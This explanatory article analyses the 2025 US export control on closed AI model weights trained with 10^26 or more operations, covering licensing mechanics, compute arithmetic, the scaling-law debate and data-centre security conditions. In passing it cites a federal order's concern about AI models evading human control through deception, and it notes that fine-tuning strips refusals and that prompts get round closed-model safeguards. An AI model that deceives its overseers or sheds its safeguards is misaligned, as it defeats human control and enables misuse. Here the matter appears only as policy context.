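# The 2025 US export control on AI model weights and its 10^26-operation training-compute threshold

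## Export licenses, model weights and training compute

In January 2025 the United States put the weights of some AI models on its list of export-controlled technology. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and whoever holds them can run, copy and modify the model. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, a company needed a license to send abroad the weights of an unpublished, or "closed-weight", model trained with 10^26 or more arithmetic operations. Models whose weights anyone can download were exempt, and so were closed models less powerful than the best downloadable one. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* calls these the first export controls on model weights. They never took practical effect, because on May 13, 2025, two days before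 companies had to comply, the new administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and had told officials not to enforce it (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The entry for model weights stayed in the regulations until November 19, 2026, when a new rule on advanced chips deleted it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

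The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used a threshold of 10^26 operations because it considered training compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, though it acknowledged that better measures might emerge. Developers have since drawn more of their models' capability from work done after pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. The rule is therefore a useful test of whether a compute threshold can identify the models that a licensing office should review.

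### How the licensing system works

US export control rests on several statutes, including the Arms Export Control Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*). The State Department licenses weapons, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactor equipment. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

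An exporter first has to determine whether the EAR cover the item. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* sets the scope of the regulations. They cover everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign-made goods that contain US parts or were made with US technology or equipment. The provisions on goods made with US technology or equipment are called foreign direct product rules. The EAR don't cover published information or published software. An item that is "subject to the EAR" doesn't necessarily need a license, and most commercial goods don't.

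The Commerce Control List identifies the items that get closer attention. Each entry has a five-character code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit gives the category. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* lists 0 for nuclear materials, 1 for chemicals, microorganisms and toxins, 2 for materials processing, 3 for electronics and 4 for computers. The letter gives the type of item, such as A for equipment, D for software and E for technology, meaning the know-how needed to develop, produce or use something. The 2025 rule created ECCN 4E091 for model weights, which classified them as computer technology, alongside blueprints and technical data, rather than as software. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are labeled EAR99.

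Each entry also gives the reasons for the control, such as regional stability or anti-terrorism, which together with the destination determine whether the exporter needs a license. An exporter may also need a license because of the buyer or the intended use, even for an EAR99 item. Most entries' restrictions cover only some countries, but the weights entry applied to every destination.

An exporter who needs a license may be able to use a license exception instead of applying for one. A license exception is a standing permission with conditions. The exporter checks that the shipment meets them, keeps the records and ships. The 2025 rule included an exception for small quantities of AI chips that required the exporter only to notify BIS.

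Everyone else must apply for a license, and the regulations state in advance how officials will treat applications. Under a presumption of approval, officials expect to grant the license unless they find a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, they expect to refuse it unless the applicant persuades them otherwise, and under a policy of denial, an application has little chance of success. For chip exports to most countries, the 2025 rule set a presumption of approval up to a national allocation of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip computing power in US controls, for the years 2025 to 2027. Once a country had used up its allocation, a policy of denial applied. The Congressional Research Service notes that sanctioned countries and entities face a policy of denial for all products, including those not on the control list. For model weights,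 BIS set a presumption of denial for most of the world and a license exception for companies headquartered in the United States or 18 partner countries.

A company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also makes an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) treats the release as a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently took citizenship or permanent residency. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for university staff, lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as ways this can happen. The definition includes technology, which is how BIS classified model weights, but excludes object code, the compiled form in which most software ships. On the ordinary reading, an AI laboratory in San Francisco that gave a Brazilian engineer access to controlled weights would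 have exported them to Brazil. BIS waived the license requirement for deemed exports to people employed by companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 partner countries.

### Sending a file and answering a query

The same section defines an export as any shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner". With a few exceptions, this applies whether the item is sent physically or electronically, and whether or not anyone pays for it. A developer that copies its model's weights to a server it rents in Singapore has exported them, even if no one outside the company ever sees the file. This was the ordinary case the 2025 rule was meant to cover, since developers often keep copies of their models in foreign data centers to serve customers there faster.

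Using a model from abroad is a separate matter, on which BIS settled its view in 2009. In October 2008 a company had asked whether renting out computing power over the internet was an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) answered the following January that the service was not subject to the EAR, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". If the provider also sent the customer controlled software to make the service work, that would be an export. The provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. However, a US person who knows that a service will directly assist in making missiles for certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere, needs a license whether or not anything crosses a border.

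Five years later the Bureau of Industry and Security extended this reasoning from raw computing power to finished programs. Its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concerned an online store whose customers ran applications in the cloud without downloading them. The agency observed that the foreign user sends data to the US server and gets processed data back, and concluded that no software is exported, though technology might be. It applied this conclusion even to foreign government users of encryption software that they would have needed a license to receive. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), remote use was not an export so long as users could not download the program and received no code, license key or controlled technology. The November 2026 rule narrowed this position for data centers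 that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries.

A chatbot fits the 2014 facts closely. When someone in Nairobi types a question, the text travels to a data center in Virginia, where the model runs, and the answer is sent back while the weights stay in Virginia. The same holds for an application programming interface (API), through which a customer's software sends requests to a model and receives its outputs. BIS stated that the 2025 rule likewise imposed no new restrictions on access through apps and APIs, and presented that access as the way foreign users would keep benefiting from the strongest American models.

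### What changes hands with the weights

The case for the distinction is that a holder of the weights can do things an API customer cannot, even though the user in Nairobi gets the same answers either way.

A language model is a program that passes its input through a long series of multiplications and additions. The design of those steps, called the architecture, is often public or possible to reverse-engineer. The weights are the numbers the program multiplies by, and before training they produce gibberish. According to BIS, training a leading model took thousands of advanced chips running for months. The resulting weights are stored as a file. At two bytes per number, a common format, the weights of a model with 405 billion parameters take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. BIS worried that weights are so hard to make but so easy to copy. If a malicious group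 obtained a set of weights even once, further spread would be hard to prevent, and a terrorist group with a copy could have the model's full abilities permanently.

The second difference is safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse requests for help with things like making a nerve agent, and they can add filters that check the API's inputs and outputs. Someone who holds the weights can run the model without the filters and remove the refusals through fine-tuning, a short course of extra training. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration reported in a 2024 study of models with widely available weights that this takes far less skill and computing power than building a model. A company that serves its model through an API can watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can't do this for copies run from released weights. Removing the weights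 from a download site doesn't affect copies people already have, and the French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which no central party can withdraw a file.

The difference between open and closed models is one of degree. The NTIA also noted that users get around the safeguards of closed models with cleverly worded prompts, or by fine-tuning through the API where a developer offers that. The weights of a very large model are of limited use to someone without the hardware to run it. Large models tend to run in commercial data centers, so the authorities have a company to approach. The features of open models that worry export officials are also the ones that lawful users value. For example, a hospital can run a model on its own machines without sending patient records to the developer.

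### Training stages and the arithmetic of 10^26

Training has two broad parts, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the model reads a very large body of data, mostly text and code, as tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict the next one. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Post-training is all the training that follows, including fine-tuning on selected examples, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well, and distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another. Inference means running the finished model. It can also use a lot of compute, because many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, but it doesn't change the weights.

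The rule's unit was the operation, a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication or one addition. Technical papers call it a FLOP, for floating-point operation. Nobody counts such steps one by one. For pretraining, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters (roughly, the number of weights) and D the number of tokens in the training run. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues used the formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and it has been the standard rough estimate since.

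The 6 in the formula 6ND is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. In the forward pass, which produces a prediction, the model multiplies each of its N weights by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per weight, or 2N. The backward pass then goes back through the layers and makes two calculations at each. One finds how the error depends on the layer's weights, which is used to adjust them. The other finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which is used to correct the layer before. Across all layers, each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4N. The total is 6N per token, or 6ND for D tokens. The formula leaves out some work, chiefly the comparisons between tokens in the same passage. These grow with the length of the passage, but they add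 little in a large model processing passages of ordinary length.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, shows where the line fell. Among well-known models with published weights, it had used the most training compute when the rule appeared. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations,

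which is also the figure Meta reports. The threshold was about 2.6 times higher. To reach it with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed some 41 trillion tokens. With the same data, it would have needed a model of about 1.07 trillion parameters. Raising both by a little over 60 percent would also have done it.

A model's size alone is a poor guide to its training compute. Many newer models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only part of the network, so N in the formula counts only the parameters that each token uses. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, its compute comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the Llama figure, although it has more parameters.

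Post-training compute is harder for outsiders to estimate. Fine-tuning follows the same formula, usually with far fewer tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates attempts at each task, using about 2N operations per token, and the developer then trains on some or all of them, using about 6N per token. The total depends on how many attempts the model made at each task, how long they were and how many the developer kept, and companies seldom publish those numbers.

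## How 10^26 operations became a legal line, 2023 to January 2025

The number 10^26 entered US policy as a reporting threshold. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies building "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these models mainly by what they could do. Such a model was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters, and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such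 uses.

A company can't tell from that definition whether it has to report a model until it has tested the model. The order therefore directed the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, and it set temporary ones in the meantime. These required companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters had to report those with a theoretical maximum capacity above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that rate would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

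Developers above the line had to report to the government their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behavior. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president gather information about industries that supply the national defense. The reporting requirement didn't stop anyone from training, selling or exporting a model.

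BIS sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent reporting system that September. Under the proposal (Federal Register, 2024), a company would notify BIS every quarter of training runs above 10^26 operations, including any planned for the next six months, and then answer follow-up questions within 30 days. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that complying would take new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. It described the threshold for models as above "all or virtually all models in use", and intended it to cover future models.

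### From reporting to licensing

Four months later, BIS used the same number to decide which weights needed an export license. The reporting duty soon ended. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, President Trump rescinded the executive order on January 20, 2025, a week after the export rule took effect. The export rule was based on a different law, the Export Control Reform Act, and remained in place.

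A badly placed threshold does more harm when it triggers a licensing requirement than when it triggers a report. Reporting a harmless model takes some staff time, but a developer that needs a license to export one may lose the chance to place it with a Brazilian cloud company, because of the presumption of denial. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, officials can still ask for a report later, but they can't recall weights that a developer has lawfully shipped. Developers also have more reason to stay under a threshold that can block a sale than under one that only requires them to fill out a questionnaire.

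The export rule also relied more heavily on the threshold than the executive order had. The order used it as a provisional substitute for a definition based on dangerous capabilities, but the export rule had no such definition. A closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations needed a license whether or not anyone had shown that it could help with a weapon, unless it was less powerful than the best published model.

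Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators should attach light, provisional duties to crude measures of risk and keep burdensome or final ones for better measures. They added that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold, other things being equal. BIS made the requirement much stricter but kept the threshold at 10^26 operations, although it narrowed the control by exempting open-weight models and easing exports to companies from partner countries. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, similarly argued that compute thresholds were fine for getting the leading laboratories to talk to the government but would probably be ineffective in any regulation that imposed real costs on developers.

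### How BIS justified the number

In the preamble to the export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first defended using compute as a proxy for performance. It had consulted technical experts across the government, and it cited research showing that performance depends largely on the number of parameters, dataset size and compute. BIS acknowledged that researchers disagreed about whether parameters or data mattered more, but said they generally agreed that "given a fixed model architecture", more compute goes with better performance.

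BIS also cited industry practice as a sign that developers themselves rely on the relationship between compute and capability. Developers of advanced models set a "compute budget", a fixed number of operations for the run, before training starts. A developer therefore usually knows well in advance whether a model will exceed the threshold. BIS promised to consider better measures of capability if they appeared.

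BIS set the threshold no lower because a license requirement for American models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would have been ineffective. Companies already stored the weights of such models in many countries, and foreign developers offered models of that class. BIS thought it had more leverage above the threshold, because training at that scale required large numbers of advanced chips, and many foreign developers used chips made with US technology.

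BIS justified imposing controls by saying that existing models had already shown "concerning capabilities" and that government experts agreed the next generation, trained on 10^26 operations, would significantly lower the barriers to activities that threaten national security. This concern drew on two assessments from 2024. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence warned that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyber operations, and the Department of Homeland Security reached a similar conclusion about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

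The argument about foreign supply is the most specific part of this case. It is a market-based reason for putting the line above the models already widespread in January 2025, but it isn't evidence that danger begins at 10^26 operations. BIS published no test results linking that amount of compute to a particular capability, and the claim about the next generation was a forecast by experts. A threshold chosen this way also goes out of date as foreign developers catch up, which BIS expected.

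### What the scaling laws measured

The research behind the proxy concerns "scaling laws", regular relationships between the resources used in training and the quality of a model's predictions. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the paper behind the 6ND formula, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many Transformer language models, the type that most later chatbots use. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the parameters that encode the vocabulary and word positions. The datasets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

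The main measure was test loss, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, averaged over the test text. Lower is better, since a loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5 percent for the correct token, and a loss of 2 to about 14 percent.

When a developer divides a compute budget in the best way between model size and training, and has enough data, the loss follows a power law:

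L(C) ≈ (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, C is the number of operations and C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as how the text is split into tokens. Using ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), or about 0.89, an 11 percent reduction. Doubling the compute reduces the loss by a little over 3 percent. Kaplan and colleagues found that this relationship held over about eight orders of magnitude of compute.

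This is strong evidence that compute matters, but the curve is smooth, with no natural threshold at 10^26 or any other round number. Going from 10^25 operations to 10^26 lowers the predicted loss by the same proportion as going from 10^24 to 10^25. The experiments were also far smaller than the models BIS had in mind. On the paper's standard training schedule, the largest model would have taken about 1.2 × 10^21 operations, roughly 1/85,000 of the threshold. Extrapolating that far was still reasonable, because developers had since trained much larger models and kept finding gains.

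The disagreement that BIS mentioned was about how to divide the compute budget between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any increase on a larger model. With ten times the compute, a developer would use about 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much data. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links this advice to the development of very large models such as GPT-3. A DeepMind team concluded in 2022 that parameters and data should grow about equally, so the same tenfold increase would mean roughly 3.2 times as much of each. The dispute did little to weaken compute as a regulatory measure, since the 6ND formula counts both parameters and data.

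The phrase "given a fixed model architecture" is a much bigger qualification. Kaplan and colleagues found that a Transformer's proportions hardly matter. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. But they compared models built and trained in much the same way, while a licensing officer has to compare models from different companies and years, with different designs, data and training methods. Among such models, one trained with 9 × 10^25 operations can easily be better than one trained with 1.1 × 10^26, even though only the weaker one needs a license.

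In the same preamble, BIS said that closed models were ahead of open ones partly because the developers of closed models had proprietary algorithms that got more capability from the same computing resources. If so, two models trained with equal compute can differ in capability, which the license was meant to control.

### The 2024 debate over compute thresholds

Researchers had debated these limits for months before the export rule appeared. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain, and changing too fast, to support a fixed number. No government had justified its choice of 10^26 or of 10^25, the line in the European Union's AI Act. BIS later gave a reason for its choice, but it concerned foreign supply and not Hooker's question of where risk increases.

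Hooker's main evidence was that small models kept overtaking big ones. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best scores among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from an average of about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. Meta's Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. Better data, fine-tuning and techniques applied when a model is running could raise performance while adding little or nothing to the count of training operations.

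These comparisons use parameters rather than operations. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, against 3.5 trillion for Falcon. By the 6ND formula, training took about 7 × 10^23 operations for the Llama model and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. Falcon has more than twenty times as many parameters but used only about five times as many operations. Hooker's point still holds, since the better model used far less compute, but leaderboard comparisons based on parameters overstate how quickly compute was losing its value as a guide.

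The other objection was that scaling laws predict loss, while officials care about abilities such as planning a cyberattack. Hooker noted that some abilities, including writing code, had improved fairly predictably with scale while others had moved erratically, and that researchers often fitted scaling laws to fewer than 100 models. The executive order's biological threshold showed how such a limit could fail. One model, xTrimoPGLM, had exceeded it sixfold without an obvious jump in risk, and a developer could avoid it by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

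Heim and Koessler accepted much of this. They described a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Each link is imperfect, so compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. They defended it only as a first filter for identifying the few models that regulators should examine. Compute is easy to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before training. Cloud providers can verify it without seeing the model's design or data. A 10^26 threshold also spares small companies, since that many operations would cost about $70 million at the optimistic rental price they assumed. For models the filter identifies, they argued that restrictions should depend on tests of dangerous capabilities.

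They compared this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks. Reaching that threshold doesn't prove that a platform is harmful. The EU's AI Act similarly lets a developer above 10^25 operations argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The export rule had no equivalent provision for a developer whose tests showed a model to be harmless. The developer could make that argument in a license application, but for most of the world the application would face a presumption of denial.

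Heim and Koessler thought Hooker's critique lacked nuance about what thresholds were for. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* also defended thresholds, arguing that the leading language models had consistently been trained with the most compute. That is a good reason to look at high-compute models first, but a weaker reason to restrict them without a further test. On that question the two academic papers were closer than their tone suggests, since neither supports using compute alone to decide what a company may do with a model. Hooker wanted compute to be one measure among several, and Heim and Koessler wanted a second stage based on capabilities.

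### What an export trigger has to do

Under an export licensing threshold, an exporter has to be able to tell before shipment whether a model is covered, and the agency has to be able to check. The threshold should also be stable enough for companies to plan around, hard to evade, and limited to things that foreign buyers can't readily get elsewhere.

A developer can calculate a model's training compute from the number of parameters and tokens it used, without asking anyone. Hooker preferred a moving threshold that would select the top 5 to 10 percent of models on an index of several measures. That might suit an agency choosing which models to audit each year, but an exporter couldn't apply it without knowing how everyone else's models scored. Heim and Koessler, who had early oversight in mind, objected that capability tests come too late to guide training. This matters less for export licensing,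 because an exporter usually needs the results only when the weights are about to leave the country. Developers that move unfinished weights between data centers in different countries would need them sooner.

A very large training run is hard to hide from the agency. Heim and Koessler calculated that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, 10,000 A100s would need about a year to reach the threshold, and real training runs are slower. A run of that size leaves rental contracts and usage logs that an investigator can compare with the developer's compute figure. Capability scores are harder to check because small differences in how testers word a question can change the result.

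A fixed threshold stays the same for every company from year to year, but the set of models above it changes quickly. According to Heim and Koessler, training compute for notable models grows about fourfold a year. At that pace, developers would go from the compute used for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to the threshold in about eight months. More efficient algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the line. But they also bring powerful models within reach of smaller companies, and Heim and Koessler noted that an agency might raise the line to avoid burdening them.

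A developer could evade the threshold if it could lower its operation count without making the model worse. Heim and Koessler thought this was difficult, because with a given architecture and algorithm, less compute means less capability. Hooker was more worried about the counting rules. It was unclear which operations to count for mixture-of-experts models, combinations of separately trained models, or models that one company started training and another continued. BIS settled part of this by counting fine-tuning and excluding data collection and curation. Heim and Koessler would have counted only pretraining, because fine-tuning then typically added about 1 percent to the total, but reasoning models soon made that judgment harder to defend.

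Foreign availability matters far more for an export control than for a domestic reporting rule. The government may want to know about a dangerous American model even if a foreign company sells one as good, but refusing to export the American model achieves little in that case. Comparing operation counts can't establish whether the foreign model is as good, because the two developers may have used different methods. BIS therefore had to compare performance, and it used benchmark scores to decide which closed models were behind the best published model and therefore exempt.

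## What the January 2025 rule required of weight exporters

A developer with a closed model above the threshold had to determine whether the control list covered its weights, and then whether the recipient qualified for an exception from the license requirement. The relevant provisions were in several parts of the Export Administration Regulations. BIS also explained them in the rule's preamble, the discussion before the legal text, but its explanation doesn't always match the provisions, which bind the exporter where the two conflict.

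### The entry on the control list

In ECCN 4E091, the Bureau of Industry and Security controlled the "parameters" of any AI model "trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations'". A technical note defines parameters as any value a model learns during training, which includes weights and biases (constants the model adds to its intermediate results). The entry doesn't mention a model's source code, architecture or training data. Under this entry, a developer could send a foreign partner the program that runs the model without a license, but not the model's parameters.

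The count of operations included pretraining and all later training. Two notes excluded published weights, lightly modified versions of them, and closed models less powerful than the most powerful published one. In the preamble, BIS set the threshold at "more than" 10^26 operations rather than "10^26 or more", but the difference is too small to matter because developers estimate their counts.

BIS also ruled out the license exceptions that exporters of other technology commonly use. For example, the entry for weights expressly bars License Exception STA, which lets companies send many controlled items to close allies without applying for a license. The only exception left was License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), which BIS created in the same rule for chips and weights.

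### Which transfers required a license

The license requirement covered exports, reexports and in-country transfers to every destination. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a foreign country. If an American laboratory lawfully sent its weights to a company in Tokyo, that company needed its own authorization to pass them to a customer in Seoul or to another firm in Tokyo.

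A list of 19 countries determined how hard it was to get that authorization. They were the United States, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS said it had chosen places where the government guarded against the diversion of AI technology and where companies could put advanced models to good use. The list included only ten of the European Union's 27 members, leaving out Poland and Austria among others. It also left out India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland.

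BIS gave inconsistent accounts of how it would review applications. In one passage of the preamble, it wrote that it would presume denial for "every license application" involving these weights, so that officials would examine each recipient with the same care. In a later passage, it limited that presumption to destinations outside the listed countries and promised a presumption of approval within them. The provision it enacted, section 742.6(b)(14), differs from both accounts. In the plain-text copy held by AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025), the provision sets a presumption of denial for end users if they or their ultimate parents are headquartered outside the listed countries. It contains no presumption of approval.

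Law firms summarized the policy differently for their clients. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) followed the second passage of the preamble and sorted applications by destination. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* extended the presumption of approval to companies headquartered in a listed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) mentioned only a presumption of denial.

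The difference would have mattered to an Indian software company with an office in London. Its application would have had a presumption of approval if judged by destination but a presumption of denial if judged by headquarters. BIS enacted the headquarters test, which suits the purpose of the control better because a company that holds the weights in London can copy them to its head office in minutes. The confusion was less serious for companies from listed countries, since most of them could use the exception instead of applying.

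The waiver for deemed exports covered only "permanent regular employees" of companies from listed countries, although BIS's preamble described it as covering anyone those companies employed. A laboratory in San Francisco would have needed a license to show the weights to a visiting Brazilian professor who wasn't on its staff.

### License Exception AIA and its storage conditions

License Exception AIA allowed companies from listed countries to receive weights almost anywhere. The recipient or its ultimate parent had to be headquartered in a listed country, and BIS stated in the preamble that a company whose ultimate parent was elsewhere could not use the exception. The recipient also could not be located in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The exception was narrower for chips, because the recipient also had to be located in a listed country.

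A weight exporter that met the conditions did not have to ask BIS for permission or tell it about the transfer. Nor did it have to obtain a signed certification from the buyer and, for very large orders, send it to BIS, as chip exporters did. It had to keep records, but BIS would have had no routine way of learning where copies of a controlled model were.

The main safeguard was physical and digital security where the weights were stored. The facility had to comply with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of the guidelines BIS wrote for large data centers, in supplement no. 10 to part 748. BIS set the compliance date for these paragraphs at January 15, 2026, eight months after the date for the license requirement.

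For general security, paragraph 14 required the facility to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's security program for cloud services, plus nine further controls. An accredited outside assessor had to attest to this every year. The server rooms could have no windows, and the operator needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

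Paragraph 15 dealt specifically with AI models. It required the operator to keep the weights on dedicated devices that held no other organization's data, which ruled out renting part of a shared server. The operator also had to review every interface that might give access to the weights, determine how much data each one legitimately needed to send out, and cap its output at that rate. If that rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, secured API.

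Many commercial services would have exceeded that rate. Transferring an 810-gigabyte file, the size of the Llama model described earlier, over six months requires about 51 kilobytes per second. A chatbot sends out that much text when it writes 13,000 tokens per second across all its users, at about four bytes per token. BIS would have allowed such a service only through the narrow kind of API.

Under paragraph 18, anyone with unescorted access to the data center had to pass a check against US sanctions lists. The operator had to exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or an arms-embargoed country, and more closely vet former employees of companies from those places. It also needed a program to detect insiders who might steal or misuse the weights.

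It isn't entirely clear whether these conditions applied inside the listed countries, so a cautious exporter would have met them everywhere. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the paragraph authorizing transfers of weights makes secure storage a condition without distinguishing listed countries from others. However, the parallel rule for approved data center operators attaches the condition only to sites outside the listed countries, and BIS wrote elsewhere in the preamble that it was targeting places with a heightened risk of diversion.

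### Weights trained outside the United States

BIS used a new foreign direct product rule to claim jurisdiction over some models trained abroad by foreign companies. Ordinarily, the agency would not be involved if a French company trained a model in Paris and sent it to another country. Under the new rule, weights that met the description in ECCN 4E091 were subject to US rules if a "plant" outside the United States had produced them and the plant, or a "major component" of it, was itself subject to US rules and belonged to certain entries for advanced chips and computers. BIS wrote the rule in manufacturing terms, so the plant is a data center, its chips and servers are the major components, and the weights are the product.

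The provision set no minimum share of training that had to be done on the controlled chips. Further work on a model also didn't remove it from US jurisdiction. BIS specified that the control still applied after fine-tuning, even on uncontrolled hardware, and after quantization, which shrinks a model by storing each number less precisely.

Weights under US jurisdiction did not always need an export license. A French company that moved its weights to a secure data center in Spain could use License Exception AIA, as an American company could. For license applications, the new provision referred exporters to the review policy for chips, which included national allocations of computing power that make no sense for model weights. This looks like a drafting error, since the Bureau of Industry and Security said in the preamble that foreign weights would get the same treatment as American ones.

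The provision depended on another change in the same rule. Cleary Gottlieb explains that the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips had previously covered foreign-made chips bound for certain groups of countries, which did not include close allies. BIS extended it to chips going anywhere. Without that extension, a chip made in Taiwan and shipped to France might not have been subject to US rules, in which case the weights trained on it would not have been either. BIS didn't explain what this meant for chips already running in French data centers.

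CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argues that the rule's reach could backfire. Weights trained on US-controlled hardware came under US export controls unless the developer published them, which gave countries outside the listed group a reason to favor open models. Governments that wanted their companies to sell freely had this incentive, but it would have been weaker for developers whose business depended on keeping their weights secret.

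### Chips, cloud services and API access

The weight control restricted who could receive a model trained above the threshold. It was the smaller part of a scheme that also limited chip exports to restrict who could train one. The chip limits were measured in TPP, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. A buyer outside the listed and arms-embargoed countries could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, or roughly 1,700 advanced chips according to a White House estimate cited by Morrison Foerster. The ordinary national allocation was 790 million TPP. Companies that passed BIS's vetting could build up about 5.1 billion TPP per country by 2027, a limit meant to keep them about a year behind the largest training clusters. In 16-bit arithmetic, the national allocation comes to about 4.9 × 10^19 operations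 per second. A single cluster of that size, running at 40 percent of full speed, would reach 10^26 operations in about two months, while one with 26.9 million TPP would take nearly five years. The chip limits alone would not have kept every such country below the threshold, and BIS also required vetted operators to promise not to train controlled models outside the listed countries without its permission.

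Cloud computing left a gap in the controls. A foreign-owned company in the United States could rent American chips, train a model and receive the weights without anything crossing a border. BIS responded by adding "red flag 28" to its guidance on how exporters should check their customers. It applied to a provider whose computing services helped train a controlled model for a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, outside the listed countries. The provider was to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one before exporting.

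A red flag requires a company to investigate but does not by itself require a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule on chip manufacturing issued the same week, describes the standard practice. The company has to look into the end use, the end user and the final destination, and if it can't resolve its doubts, it should ask BIS for guidance or apply for a license. If a provider did nothing about red flag 28, BIS might treat it as having aided and abetted an illegal export. ArentFox Schiff warned that this could greatly extend US export rules into training services sold within the United States.

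A cloud provider can estimate from its usage records how many operations a customer ran. But it can't tell from those records whether the customer started from published weights, which could exclude the model from the control, or did some of the training elsewhere, which could bring the model under it. The provider would have had to rely on the customer's answers for that information.

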